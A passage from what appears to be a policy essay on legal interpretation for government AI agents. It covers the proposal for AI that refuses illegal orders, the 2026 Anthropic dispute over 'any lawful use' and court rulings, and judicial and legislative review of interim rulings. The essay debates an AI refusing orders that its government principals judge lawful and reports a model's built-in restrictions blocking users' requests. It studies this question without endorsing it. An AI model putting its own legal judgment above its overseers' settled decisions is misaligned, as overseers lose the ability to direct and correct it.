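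The other reply is that a president has a better claim to settle doubtful law than a lawyer with job security, because voters choose the president and many of these questions are partly political. Elliot Richardson, a former attorney general, thought that legal advice to an administration had to take politics into account, by which he meant helping a president reach his goals lawfully. Executive Order 14215 also relies on accountability through elections. This is a good reason not to give an agency lawyer the last word. But voters cannot punish a president for an interpretation they have never seen, a second-term president will not face them again, and few people will choose a president for how he interprets "reasonable evidence" in a benefits statute.

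Both replies assume an identifiable opinion to follow or to blame. Daphna Renan, a law professor at Harvard, questioned this in *The Law Presidents Make* (2017). She found that the familiar picture of a court-like OLC issuing formal written opinions described only a brief period. Legal review had become more informal and was shared among lawyers from several agencies, who worked alongside policymakers and political leaders. In her view, this kind of review had always been a tool of the presidency, not an outside check on it.

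In an informal review, six lawyers can combine what they know about the law, the facts and the politics, and finish by evening. But an AI cannot apply the result until someone writes it down with a scope and a date. Public AI might therefore push legal review back towards written opinions. Officials might also be tempted to hold the real discussion beforehand and give counsel a finished answer to sign.

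### May Congress require an AI that refuses?

*Law-Following AI*, the 2025 proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues for agents that refuse illegal orders, leaves open a related constitutional question of whether Congress may require AI agents in the executive branch to refuse an order that rests on the president's own reading of the law. Suppose Congress funds the benefits AI on condition that it never cuts off a household with children before a hearing. The president then declares that a suspension is not a "cut-off". Should the AI obey an order to suspend such a household's benefits before a hearing?

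Congress has a good case that it may set conditions on how a government AI behaves. It controls federal spending, decides what equipment agencies may buy, and often assigns duties to particular officials. An AI is purchased equipment, so a condition on its behaviour might be no more unusual than requiring a speed limiter on a government truck. Human officials also swear to support the Constitution, and they may refuse an order they believe is unlawful, though they risk losing their jobs.

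In the president's favor, the Constitution vests the executive power in one person, who must take care that the laws are faithfully executed. The president can dismiss an official who refuses an order and appoint one who agrees. If Congress required AI agents that refused orders they judged unlawful, and those agents did most of the government's work, the president might have no one left to carry out a lawful order that the AI had misunderstood. The comparison with a speed limiter also fails here, because a limiter does not have to interpret anything.

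A narrow requirement looks easier to defend than a broad one. Congress could forbid specific actions in words that leave little to interpret, or require the AI to pause and notify a court when the president's reading of the law conflicts with a judgment. An AI with a general power to overrule the president's reading would be much closer to a rival interpreter. In 2026 the US government fought over a similar problem, but a private company, rather than Congress, had set the limits.

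### The dispute over "all lawful use"

The Department of War, the government's current name for the Department of Defense, had been using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, under a policy that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which treats most of it as undisputed.

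In January 2026 Hegseth, now Secretary of War, ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. At a meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, the department would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Formal notices followed in early March under two statutes.

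The government's argument is mainly about who is in charge. In a memo, the department complained that Anthropic had insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that military authority and operational control belonged to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company". A commander also needs to know before an operation whether the software will work. An under secretary stated in the litigation that Anthropic had suggested the department telephone it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If that is right, a private company would have been on call to interpret the limit.

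Anthropic argued in part that existing surveillance law has gaps, which Amodei had illustrated with purchased datasets. The company also told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess military operations. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

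The department is right that Anthropic has no public mandate to decide what the law means. But the company's two limits were contract terms, not interpretations of the law, and they would have ruled out some lawful uses too, as a manufacturer might refuse to certify an aircraft for a kind of flying it had not tested. The district court found that the policy was a "purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not enforce technologically, and that the company could not see how the department used Claude or shut down a model already in use. Its supposed veto was therefore only a right to object if it found out that the department had broken the terms.

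### Who decides that a use is lawful

Removing Anthropic's limits would leave "lawful" as the boundary. Inside the executive branch, the department's general counsel would usually interpret that word, subject to OLC, the attorney general and the president. Section 7 would stop the department's lawyers from officially taking a contrary position. Blanche, who publicly praised a court order against Anthropic in April, held the office whose opinions on lawfulness are controlling. The secretary, who had dismissed the services' top lawyers a year earlier, was asking suppliers to accept legality as the only limit. This doesn't show that the department planned anything illegal, but it does show that neither suppliers nor anyone else could rely much on the word "lawful" to stop a doubtful use.

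A draft contract clause for civilian agencies also named nobody to decide whether the government's purpose in using AI was lawful. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, issued the first version in March 2026. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have licensed the government to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". The AI could not have refused to produce an output or analysis because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", and the clause would have overridden any conflicting supplier terms.

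That omission would cause trouble for an AI designed to refuse illegal orders. If the AI declines to suspend payments because it thinks the statute forbids doing so, it is unclear whether it is obeying the law or following a discretionary policy of the company that trained it. The supplier could point out that the licence covers only lawful purposes, and the agency could reply that its counsel had found this one lawful. The draft required the AI to summarize its processing steps and decision points, but did not require anyone to record the legal basis for the request.

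GSA published a revised clause on 17 June 2026. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the new version pulled back from the sweeping licence. The clause was still a proposal in July, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

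### The court rulings so far

Anthropic sued in two courts because each statute has its own route to judicial review. On 27 August 2026 the California district court ruled for the company on most of its claims. It held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. It also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in section 3252, the military procurement statute, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The court accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

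The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September under a different statute, section 4713, which refers to "any person". In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it voted two to one to uphold the department's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain. The majority found ample support for the department's view that Claude posed a risk, because Anthropic trains Claude with restrictions that had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. It rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

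The two courts also described some of the same events differently. The appeals court referred to a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation, which left the department unsure that Claude would perform. The district court noted that before the department acted against Anthropic, Amodei had told it that the company had no objection to that use.

Much of the appeals case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered building restrictions into a model through training to be manipulating its design, whatever the motive. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissent by Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote that the statute does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement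 of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

The majority's reading could also affect developers other than Anthropic. A developer that trained an AI to refuse illegal orders would also be building restrictions into the AI's design. If the AI refused an order that the department's lawyers considered lawful, the department might try to exclude that developer too. It would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

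Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Either way, these cases concern the government's treatment of a supplier, and neither ruling appoints anyone to decide whether a particular use of an AI is lawful.

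### Safeguards and what they cost in speed

Publication is the easiest safeguard. If counsel have already written a ruling with reasons, posting it takes minutes, and OLC's record of next-day publication suggests that careful legal opinions need not wait for months. Writing for the public may take counsel an extra day, because they will expect hostile readers. Secret rulings take longer to publish because someone has to remove classified details. The agency could send the full version to a legislative committee at once and publish a shortened one by a fixed date. It should also publish the number of requests for advice that officials withdrew, and counsel should log each request before they answer it. Otherwise, an official who heard an unwelcome view from counsel by telephone could drop the question and take it to somebody else.

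Protection from dismissal adds no time to an ordinary ruling. The lawyer who signs could serve a fixed term, and the agency could remove them early only for a stated cause, with notice to the legislature. However, replacing a slow or incompetent lawyer might then take months. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Seila Law* (2020) that Congress could not protect the single head of a powerful consumer agency from dismissal by the president. Protection for a lawyer whose rulings control an AI might face a similar constitutional challenge.

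Even a protected lawyer would have to give way to the president or attorney general under section 7. The protection would still help if anyone who overruled counsel had to do so in writing, under their own name, in the same register. In 2011 the president would have had to sign a decision on "hostilities" that appeared beside OLC's contrary advice. An override could still be as quick as signing a document, and voters would know whom to hold responsible.

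Counsel from outside the agency would be less exposed to pressure from its managers, but they would need time to learn how its systems work. A lawyer borrowed from another department might not know that the benefits agency's payroll data run six weeks behind. The agency could keep a small group of outside lawyers who already know its systems, which might reduce the delay to a day or two. Lawyers from elsewhere in the executive branch would still answer to the same president, unlike lawyers appointed by a court or legislature. But those appointees would need security clearances for some work, and a president might object that they were taking over executive decisions.

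An AI that defends a government network cannot wait even a day for outside counsel, so outside lawyers would have to rule in advance on the responses it is most likely to need, such as disconnecting an infected machine. If the AI needed a response they had not considered, agency counsel could rule alone within minutes, and an outside lawyer could check the ruling the next morning.

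## Review by a court

Federal judges do not answer to the president, so they could correct an interim ruling that agency counsel wrote under pressure. But a judge can't review an entry in the agency's register just because it looks wrong. The US Constitution gives federal courts power over "cases" and "controversies", and the courts have interpreted those words to mean that a lawsuit must meet certain conditions.

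### Getting a ruling before a judge

To challenge counsel's interpretation in court, a person needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the government caused and that a judgment could repair. A household that lost its payments under the eight-week rule has standing. But suppose counsel had ruled instead that a payroll mismatch never counts as "reasonable evidence", and the AI had kept paying people it should have stopped paying. Only the government would have lost money, and federal courts rarely let people sue just because they pay taxes. The agency could therefore leave a mistake in recipients' favor uncorrected for as long as it liked.

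Legislators often lack standing too. Ten members of Congress sued over the Libya campaign in 2011, and a federal judge in Washington dismissed the case for lack of standing without deciding what "hostilities" meant.

The dispute must also still be live when the judge decides it, but an interim ruling may expire before then. If the eight-week rule lapses after 30 days and the agency restores the payments, government lawyers can ask the judge to dismiss the case as moot. Courts make an exception for short disputes that are likely to recur between the same parties. Even without that exception, a household that is still owed money has a live claim, though someone who only wanted to stop the AI might not.

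The person must also show that the ruling affected them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organizations could not challenge a surveillance law because they could not show that the government was about to intercept their communications. Only the government knew whom it was monitoring. The benefits agency's notice to every affected household would avoid this problem, but when an agency keeps its rulings secret, possible plaintiffs can only guess whether they were affected.

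A federal agency could also argue that an interim ruling is too provisional to challenge, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on judicial review of agencies, usually allows review only of "final" agency action. Congress could rule out that argument by making interim rulings reviewable from the day counsel sign them.

Readings of the law on war, surveillance and spending often fail at least one of these tests, so a government can't assume that a court will eventually correct its lawyers.

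### Automatic referral

A statute could require the agency to send every interim ruling to a court, so that review would not depend on a claimant finding a lawyer. But US federal courts do not give advisory opinions. In 1793 President Washington's government asked the Supreme Court justices for legal advice about American neutrality in the war between Britain and France. The justices declined, and federal courts have refused such requests ever since. Because the courts base this rule on the Constitution, Congress can't remove it with an ordinary statute. If the agency merely asked a court whether a payroll mismatch is "reasonable evidence", the court would probably refuse to answer.

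Other legal systems allow such questions. Canada's federal government can refer them to the country's Supreme Court, and the governor and legislature of Massachusetts can put them to the state's highest court. In the European Union, a national court hearing a case can ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg for a preliminary ruling on what EU law means, and then apply the answer. Similarly, a US federal court can often certify a question of state law to the state's highest court instead of predicting how that court would rule, which is known as an "Erie guess". Preliminary rulings and certified questions both start from a real dispute and produce an answer that other courts can use.

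A federal benefits agency could structure its referral the same way. The AI would select 50 households under the new ruling, and the agency would formally decide to suspend their payments. The agency would then have to ask a court to confirm the 50 decisions. The households would be the opposing parties and would have a publicly funded lawyer. The agency would keep paying them until judgment and could claim the money back if it won. The households would have something to lose, and the judge could not decide their cases without interpreting the phrase. If the agency dropped the cases because it expected to lose, the ruling would lapse and counsel could not reissue it.

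This design seems safer than copying the FISA court, which also acts without waiting for anyone to sue. FISA judges approve surveillance of a particular target, much as other judges approve a search of a particular house. A request to approve one reading of the law for 51,000 files has no such target and looks more like a request for advice.

### How fast courts decide

The Court of Justice of the European Union took 16.9 months on average to give a preliminary ruling in 2025, according to its *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*. At that pace, the benefits agency would need about 17 consecutive 30-day interim rulings while it waited for an answer. The court's expedited procedure took 7.4 months and its urgent procedure 3.4.

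Few cases get the urgent procedure. National courts requested it 32 times in 2025. The Court of Justice granted 4 of the requests and refused 11, and one was still pending at the end of the year. The other 16 needed no decision because the national court had withdrawn the request or the case had been removed from the register. *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*, an overview Gaudissart wrote as the court's deputy registrar, counts 88 cases in which someone sought one of the court's two fast procedures, about 10% of the year's new cases.

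The urgent procedure covers only certain fields, mainly asylum, borders, and cooperation between courts in civil and criminal matters, so a question about benefits would not normally qualify. It saves time partly by limiting who can submit written arguments. The parties, their own government and the EU institutions can do so, but other member states have to wait for the hearing. In an extreme emergency, the court can skip the written stage altogether. Urgent cases also delay other litigants, because they leave judges less time for the rest of their cases. The court had 1,322 cases pending at the end of 2025, 115 more than a year earlier.

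One disputed phrase can add a lot to such a backlog. Italian courts sent 110 requests for preliminary rulings in 2025, half of them in February. Gaudissart attributes the number largely to foreign nationals' challenges to their removal, which raised questions about EU asylum rules, especially the meaning of "safe country of origin". A public AI that applied a doubtful reading to 51,000 households could lead to a similar number of requests within weeks, unless one referral covered all the cases.

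Judges can act much faster on a narrower question. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), the state argued that police never need a warrant to test a suspected drunk driver's blood, because the alcohol disappears with time. The US Supreme Court rejected that general rule and, according to FindLaw, noted how much technology had shortened the wait for a warrant. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that judges in Utah had issued electronic warrants in as little as five minutes, and that officers in a Kansas county had e-mailed applications to judges' iPads and received signed warrants in less than 15. He counted 30 states with electronic applications, The New York Times reported.

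Those were some of the quickest examples. In a passage reproduced by Indiana Courts (2013), the Supreme Court cautioned that officers still need time to complete a warrant application and judges need time to review it. Police may also have to prepare a duplicate warrant before telephoning the judge, to ensure an adequate record. Standard forms save some of this time.

A judge who signs a blood warrant hears only from the police and applies a familiar test, probable cause, to one driver. This procedure is a poor way to decide what "reasonable evidence" means for 51,000 households, because they would have no chance to point out the six-week lag in the payroll data. It would work better once a court had settled what the phrase means and a judge only had to check whether a particular file met the test. The FISA court's seven-day review of emergency wiretaps is a similarly narrow check.

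None of these procedures hears both sides and settles a dispute over what the law means within 30 days. But a US court can stop the AI in the meantime. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, or even hours, if a claimant faces immediate and irreparable harm. For a family about to lose its rent money, a provisional order this week helps more than a careful decision next year. The judge considers, among other things, who is likely to win, and may decide differently after full argument.

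### Judges and the agency's expertise

For 40 years under *Chevron* (1984), federal judges often had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute that it administered, even if they thought another reading was better. The Supreme Court ended this deference on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (Office of Congressional Workplace Rights, *Loper Bright in Action*, 2025). Judges must now find the best reading themselves. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) reports that courts cited the decision more than 400 times in its first six months.

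An agency's view can still count in two ways. Under an older case, *Skidmore* (1944), judges may give it weight if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. They may also conclude that Congress meant the agency to have some discretion, and then check only that it stayed within the limits of the statute. *Loper Bright* gives "appropriate" and "reasonable" as examples of words that can leave an agency this discretion, so the benefits agency would have a fair argument that "reasonable evidence" does too. But a general power to make rules does not trigger deference by itself, according to one speaker quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*.

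Barnett and Walker (2017) studied the effect of deference in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*. They examined 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts had reviewed between 2003 and 2013, in decisions that mentioned *Chevron*. Agencies won 71% of the time overall. The table compares these results with those of an earlier study of the Supreme Court by William Eskridge and Lauren Baer.

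| How the court treated the agency's reading | Agency wins, appeals courts, 2003–2013 | Agency wins, Supreme Court, 1984–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| *Chevron* deference | 77.4% | 76.2% |
| *Skidmore* weight | 56.0% | 73.5% |
| No deference | 38.5% | 66.0% |

The appeals court figures suggest that deference doubled an agency's chances, but judges partly chose which test to apply. They could cite *Chevron* when they already agreed with the agency and find a reason not to when they disagreed. In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz (2026) tried to avoid this problem by selecting cases regardless of what they cited. He used language models to search about 500,000 published Supreme Court and appeals court decisions since 1875, and identified roughly 28,000 that involved an agency's reading of a statute. He found no consistent link between a period's deference rules and how often agencies won.

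That doesn't prove the rules are irrelevant. As Stiglitz points out, agencies may adopt bolder readings when they expect deference, which would keep their success rate steady even if the rules mattered a lot. He suspects workload matters more, because courts lack the capacity to examine most cases afresh and so tend to accept the agency's view whatever the doctrine. Automatic referral could therefore make review a formality if agencies sent judges hundreds of interim rulings a month.

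The best count of cases since *Loper Bright* comes from the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours regulation. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) covers 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after the decision. Courts agreed with the agency's reading in 52 of them (57%). Agencies won only 4 of the 19 cases in which the court found the statute clear, but 16 of the 18 in which it found that Congress had given the agency discretion. They won 27 of the other 49 cases that courts decided by finding the best reading.

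Goodwin and Holm describe the result as a significant fall from success rates above 70% under *Chevron*. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, on the other side of the argument, treats the same fall as a sign that judges are doing their job (*De Novo Review Is Working*, 2026). Two lawyers at the Justice Department, which defends agencies in court, see less change. One said in January 2026 that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes (Lucero, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*, 2026). The other, Lindsay Clayton, told the panel covered by Thomson Reuters that success rates were "pretty consistent" so far.

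The rate has probably fallen modestly, but 91 cases are too few to be sure, and the older studies chose their cases differently. The 57% figure may also understate how often courts would uphold interim rulings, because people mostly sue over readings they think they can defeat, while automatic referral would also bring in the easy cases.

Interim rulings would still start at a disadvantage, because they are new and counsel write them quickly. In Barnett and Walker's data, long-standing readings won 82.3% of the time, new ones 65.9%, and ones that contradicted the agency's earlier position 59.8%. Counsel also can't rely on *Skidmore* to get a court to consider their technical knowledge. Goodwin and Holm found that courts used any part of that test in only 15 of the 49 cases, and agencies did no better in those 15. Counsel should therefore present the payroll lag as a fact, with data, and explain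 how it led to the eight-week limit, since a judge who owes their legal opinion no deference may still find that convincing.

### One judge or three

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a court could have too much influence over AI. They imagine a single district judge, who sits at the lowest level of the federal courts, changing how every law-following AI interprets the law at once. Even an honest judge can make a mistake or hold an unusual legal philosophy, and AI agents would apply the resulting interpretation across the country. People with a lot at stake would also have more reason to pressure that judge.

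The Supreme Court has since limited one version of this problem, holding in *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025) that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions that protect people beyond the parties to a case. The Court left open whether judges may still set aside an agency's action for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. An AI that predicts what courts will do might also change its behaviour nationwide after one judgment, whatever that judgment's formal reach.

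As a remedy, O'Keefe and colleagues propose that a panel of district judges, drawn at random from around the country, be the first to hear disputes about the law governing these AI agents. They compare it to the three-judge panels that Congress requires for certain election cases, which need an unusual degree of public acceptance. The election panels are more local, because the chief judge of the regional appeals court chooses two of the three members.

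A random draw makes it hard to shop for a friendly judge or to know in advance whom to pressure. A panel of three also protects well against a judge with unusual views, but on a question that divides the profession, the outcome still depends largely on who is drawn. Suppose 10% of district judges would reject the eight-week rule. One randomly chosen judge would reject it 10% of the time, but a majority of three, voting independently, would do so only about 3% of the time. If 40% of judges would reject it, a panel of three reduces the chance only from 40% to 35%, and even a panel of nine would reject it 27% of the time.

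Political divisions make this more likely. *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics*, by Barnett, Boyd and Walker, reviews research showing that politics influences how appeals courts review agencies' readings of the law. Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB's Court Tests* found that the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for disputes between unions and employers, won 62% of its cases before panels made up entirely of Republican appointees. That rate was nearly 30% lower than before panels of Democratic appointees. If each party had appointed half of all district judges, one in four randomly drawn panels would consist entirely of one party's appointees.

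The agency could reduce the damage by sending each question to only one panel and applying the answer everywhere until a higher court changed it. Claimants in Ohio and Oregon would then at least face the same rule. Otherwise, a second panel might reach the opposite result a month later on nearly the same facts. A quick appeal would matter more than a larger panel, because an appeals court or the Supreme Court can correct a bad ruling that came from an unlucky draw of judges.

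Three judges in different cities will usually need longer than one, since they have to find a common date and agree on reasons. The courts could remove some of the delay by drawing a panel at random each month, before anyone knew what questions it would get, and letting it sit by video. Judges from around the country already share urgent work on the FISA court, although the chief justice alone chooses its 11 members. Those judges also gain experience of surveillance during their terms. A monthly panel might never have handled a benefits case, and would need a neutral expert or a good technical summary to understand the payroll database.

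### After a reversal

If the panel rejects the eight-week rule after the AI has suspended 4,000 households under it, the suspensions would normally be unlawful from the start, because a court treats its reading as what the statute meant all along. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to "set aside" agency action that is not in accordance with law. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using this power against regulatory directives issued by lawless AI agents, and letting people cancel disadvantageous contracts that such agents draw them into. The same approach would suit a public AI that had followed a mistaken ruling in good faith, because the person harmed needs a remedy whether or not the AI meant to obey the law.

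The agency can identify the 4,000 households by the ruling number attached to each suspension. It should restore their payments without waiting for them to apply, because the people in most trouble may be the least able to fill in a form. If a second source has since confirmed an overpayment, the agency could suspend that household's payments again, but only with a new decision and a new chance to object.

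A federal court can generally order an agency to pay benefits it owed under a statute, but the Administrative Procedure Act does not allow damages for the consequences of not paying them, such as an eviction or a bank charge. Unless another law provides compensation, a family evicted after a wrongful suspension could recover its benefits but nothing for the loss of its home. The statute that permits interim rulings should therefore also provide for interest, a fixed sum for each month of wrongful suspension, and a claim for larger losses that a household can prove. If the agency had to pay these from its own budget, its managers would have a reason to keep the first batch of suspensions small.

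A reversal can also hurt people who benefited from a generous ruling. They may have spent the payments, relying on a document that a government lawyer signed. It would be fairer to apply such a reversal only to future payments, unless the claimant hid relevant facts.

Someone then has to turn the judgment into a new entry in the register. If the losing lawyers do this alone, they may read the judgment so narrowly that little changes, as happened when OLC replaced its interrogation memo. The households' lawyer could draft the entry instead, counsel could comment on it, and the judge could approve the wording as part of the order. The entry should state exactly when the old ruling ends. Within a day, the agency would report to the court how many suspensions the AI had made under the old ruling after that time, and it would have to explain any.

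An appeal should not delay the change unless a higher court pauses the judgment. If appeals courts in two regions disagree, the AI would have to apply each court's reading within that court's region until the Supreme Court settled the question. It would use the scope field in the register to determine which reading applied where.

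## Expiry dates and approval by a legislature

A legislature can review an interim ruling without waiting for a plaintiff, whereas a court can do so only after someone with a real injury brings a case. The legislature can reconsider a reading that is too generous to claimants as easily as one that is too harsh, and it can rewrite the disputed phrase. But it can also ignore a ruling, so the procedure must specify in advance what happens if it does.

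Under most review systems, a rule stays in force unless somebody acts against it. UK ministers make most of their regulations, known as statutory instruments, this way. Under the "made negative" procedure, a minister signs an instrument into law and lays it before Parliament. If neither House rejects it within 40 days, Parliament counts as having consented. *Living on a prayer (motion)* reports that 904 instruments, or 65% of those laid in the 2019–21 session, used this procedure.

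With an expiry date, a rule still takes effect at once, but it lapses on a fixed day unless the legislature votes for it. If the legislature does nothing, the rule ends instead of staying in force. If the benefits agency's eight-week rule runs from 2 March to 1 April, the agency has to persuade legislators to find time for a vote, while opponents only have to wait.

Each ruling should also state which reading applies if it lapses. Otherwise, once the eight-week rule ends, the AI would have no settled meaning of "reasonable evidence" to apply on 2 April. Here the fallback would be the narrower reading, which requires a second source.

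### Covid-19 regulations in the United Kingdom

The British form of this mechanism is the "made affirmative" procedure. The instrument usually takes effect before Parliament votes on it, but it stays law only if the House of Commons and, in most cases, the House of Lords approve it within a set period, often 28 or 40 days. Ministers also use the procedure outside emergencies. For example, the UK Parliament's *Approval period ends* lists corporation tax regulations whose period ended in January 2026.

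The Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Statutory Instruments Dashboard, 2020-2022* (2020) counts 582 Covid-related instruments up to 3 March 2022. Ministers made only about a fifth of them, 118, under the made affirmative procedure, which meant they would lapse without a vote in Parliament. Of these, 100 used an urgent power in the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which sets a 28-day limit. Ministers made another 417 under the made negative procedure, which does not require a vote.

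The 28 days exclude any period when both Houses are adjourned for more than four days. Fowler and Fox (2021), in *What may happen in the House of Commons Plan B Covid regulations*, calculated that regulations made on 13 December 2021 would need approval by 28 January, 46 days later. The first English lockdown began on 26 March 2020, the day after the Commons rose for an early Easter break. MPs first debated the lockdown regulations on 4 May, 39 days after they took effect, and ministers had amended them by then. An AI keeps operating during parliamentary recesses, so the limit on its interim rulings should run in calendar days.

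Votes could also come too late to matter. In March 2021 the House of Lords approved regulations on evictions 27 days after ministers laid them before Parliament. Four days later, ministers laid new ones that extended the ban by two months. Ministers also amended the rules on international travel more than 50 times before replacing them, and changed the area under local restrictions in Blackburn and Bradford twice in 12 hours. Parliament can move faster when the subject is controversial enough. On 14 December 2021 MPs approved the regulations on Covid passes one day after ministers made them. Ministers had to correct errors in those regulations the same day.

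In September 2020 the Speaker of the Commons, Lindsay Hoyle, called the government's use of its powers "totally unsatisfactory", partly because it had published important instruments only hours before they took effect. A committee of the Scottish Parliament later examined Scotland's version of the procedure. One member, Graham Simpson, said there had been nine made affirmative instruments between 2011 and 2019, and 132 between March 2020 and December 2021. In its *Inquiry into the use of the made affirmative procedure*, the committee asked the Scottish government to explain how it checks the quality of law drafted at speed. It also wanted ministers to consolidate regulations they had amended often, so that the law would be clear and accessible to everyone. An AI could keep up with 50 amendments, but a claimant challenging a suspension would struggle to work out which version applied on the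 day it was imposed.

At least one Covid instrument did lapse, but by accident. According to the Hansard Society, "a clerical oversight" meant that nobody scheduled a vote on a set of self-isolation regulations, and ministers had to replace them in January 2022. The expiry date worked as designed, but it stopped a rule that Parliament would probably have approved. A similar mistake could switch off an AI's defence of a government network overnight. The agency should remind the legislature well before each ruling lapses, and publish the reminder so that nobody can blame a lapse on not having received it.

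MPs could only accept or reject the instruments, not amend them, and the Commons had not rejected any statutory instrument since 1979. The deadline seems to have been most useful for making ministers defend their rules in public.

### Italian decree-laws

Italy attaches a harsher penalty to a lapse. Article 77 of its constitution lets the government issue decrees with the force of law in extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency. The government must present a decree to both chambers of parliament on the same day, and they have 60 days from its publication to convert it into an ordinary law. If they do not, the decree counts as never adopted, as Anro (2020) explains. Parliament may pass a separate law to deal with what happened in the meantime. (British statutes of this kind generally leave earlier actions in place.)

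For years, Italian governments avoided the penalty by reissuing lapsed decrees with the same content. The Italian Constitutional Court's *Sentenza 360/1996* (1996) describes one such series, on recycling and waste disposal. The series began in January 1994 and was still running in September 1996, so decrees with a 60-day limit had governed the subject for 32 months. In the last year of the series, the government issued a new decree roughly every two months, and parliament let each one lapse.

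The case came to the court from a criminal trial in Macerata. The defendant was accused of transporting and storing other people's waste without the required regional permit, and one clause in the decrees would have exempted some people in that position from punishment. Whether she had committed a punishable offence could therefore depend on a decree that might soon be treated as if it had never existed.

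The court struck down the clause. It reasoned that reissuing a decree postponed a deadline the constitution does not allow anyone to postpone. It also found that the practice made an extraordinary power routine, because the government kept relying on the urgency it had claimed for the first decree, and that it weakened the penalty, because people came to expect parliament to eventually validate everything done under the series of decrees. The court added that nobody could predict how long such rules would last, which was especially serious when they affected fundamental rights or had irreversible effects.

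After a decree lapses, the government may return to the subject only with substantially different rules or with new and extraordinary reasons for urgency. The delay caused by parliament's failure to convert the first decree into law does not count as a new reason. The court exempted reissued decrees that parliament had already converted, because parliament had then adopted their contents as its own. The court later became stricter, striking down a provision of a decree on local authorities even though parliament had converted the decree (Italian Constitutional Court, 2007).

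The 1996 judgment largely ended the reissuing of decrees, but governments kept using decrees heavily. They have often made conversion a matter of confidence, so a vote against the decree would bring down the government. Legislators under that pressure give a ruling little independent review.

### Keeping a lapsed ruling from coming back

Interim rulings need the same ban, which must also cover close copies. Otherwise, if the eight-week rule lapses on 1 April, counsel could sign a nine-week rule on 2 April and call it new. Italian courts have to compare the texts of two decrees and judge whether the differences are substantial. An agency with an AI can also compare effects by having the AI apply both readings to the same 51,000 files, without suspending anyone. If the AI would treat, say, 95% of the households identically, the second ruling should count as a reissue.

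Counsel should be able to rule again if the facts have changed, for example if the agency has replaced its payroll database with one that updates every week. Somebody other than counsel would have to confirm the change. The ban would also have to apply to other legal offices, or the agency could ask a neighbouring department to sign the ruling that its own lawyers no longer could.

Officials can also escape a deadline by arguing that it never started to run. The Obama administration made this argument about the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit during the Libya campaign. The period for an interim ruling should therefore begin with an event that needs no interpretation, such as counsel's signature. The agency could also build the AI to stop applying a ruling automatically on its expiry date.

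### American interim final rules

US agencies have a similar procedure, called an interim final rule. Normally an agency must publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, and respond to them when it issues the final version. An interim final rule generally takes effect immediately, and the public comments afterwards. Some statutes limit how long such rules last in particular programmes, but no general law makes them expire. By contrast, a European data protection authority's urgent measures end after three months at most.

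The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, studied a sample of 1,338 rules from 2003 to 2010. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) estimates that agencies skipped prior notice and comment for about 35% of major rules (broadly, those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more) and about 44% of other rules. Almost half of the major rules issued without prior notice and comment were interim rules.

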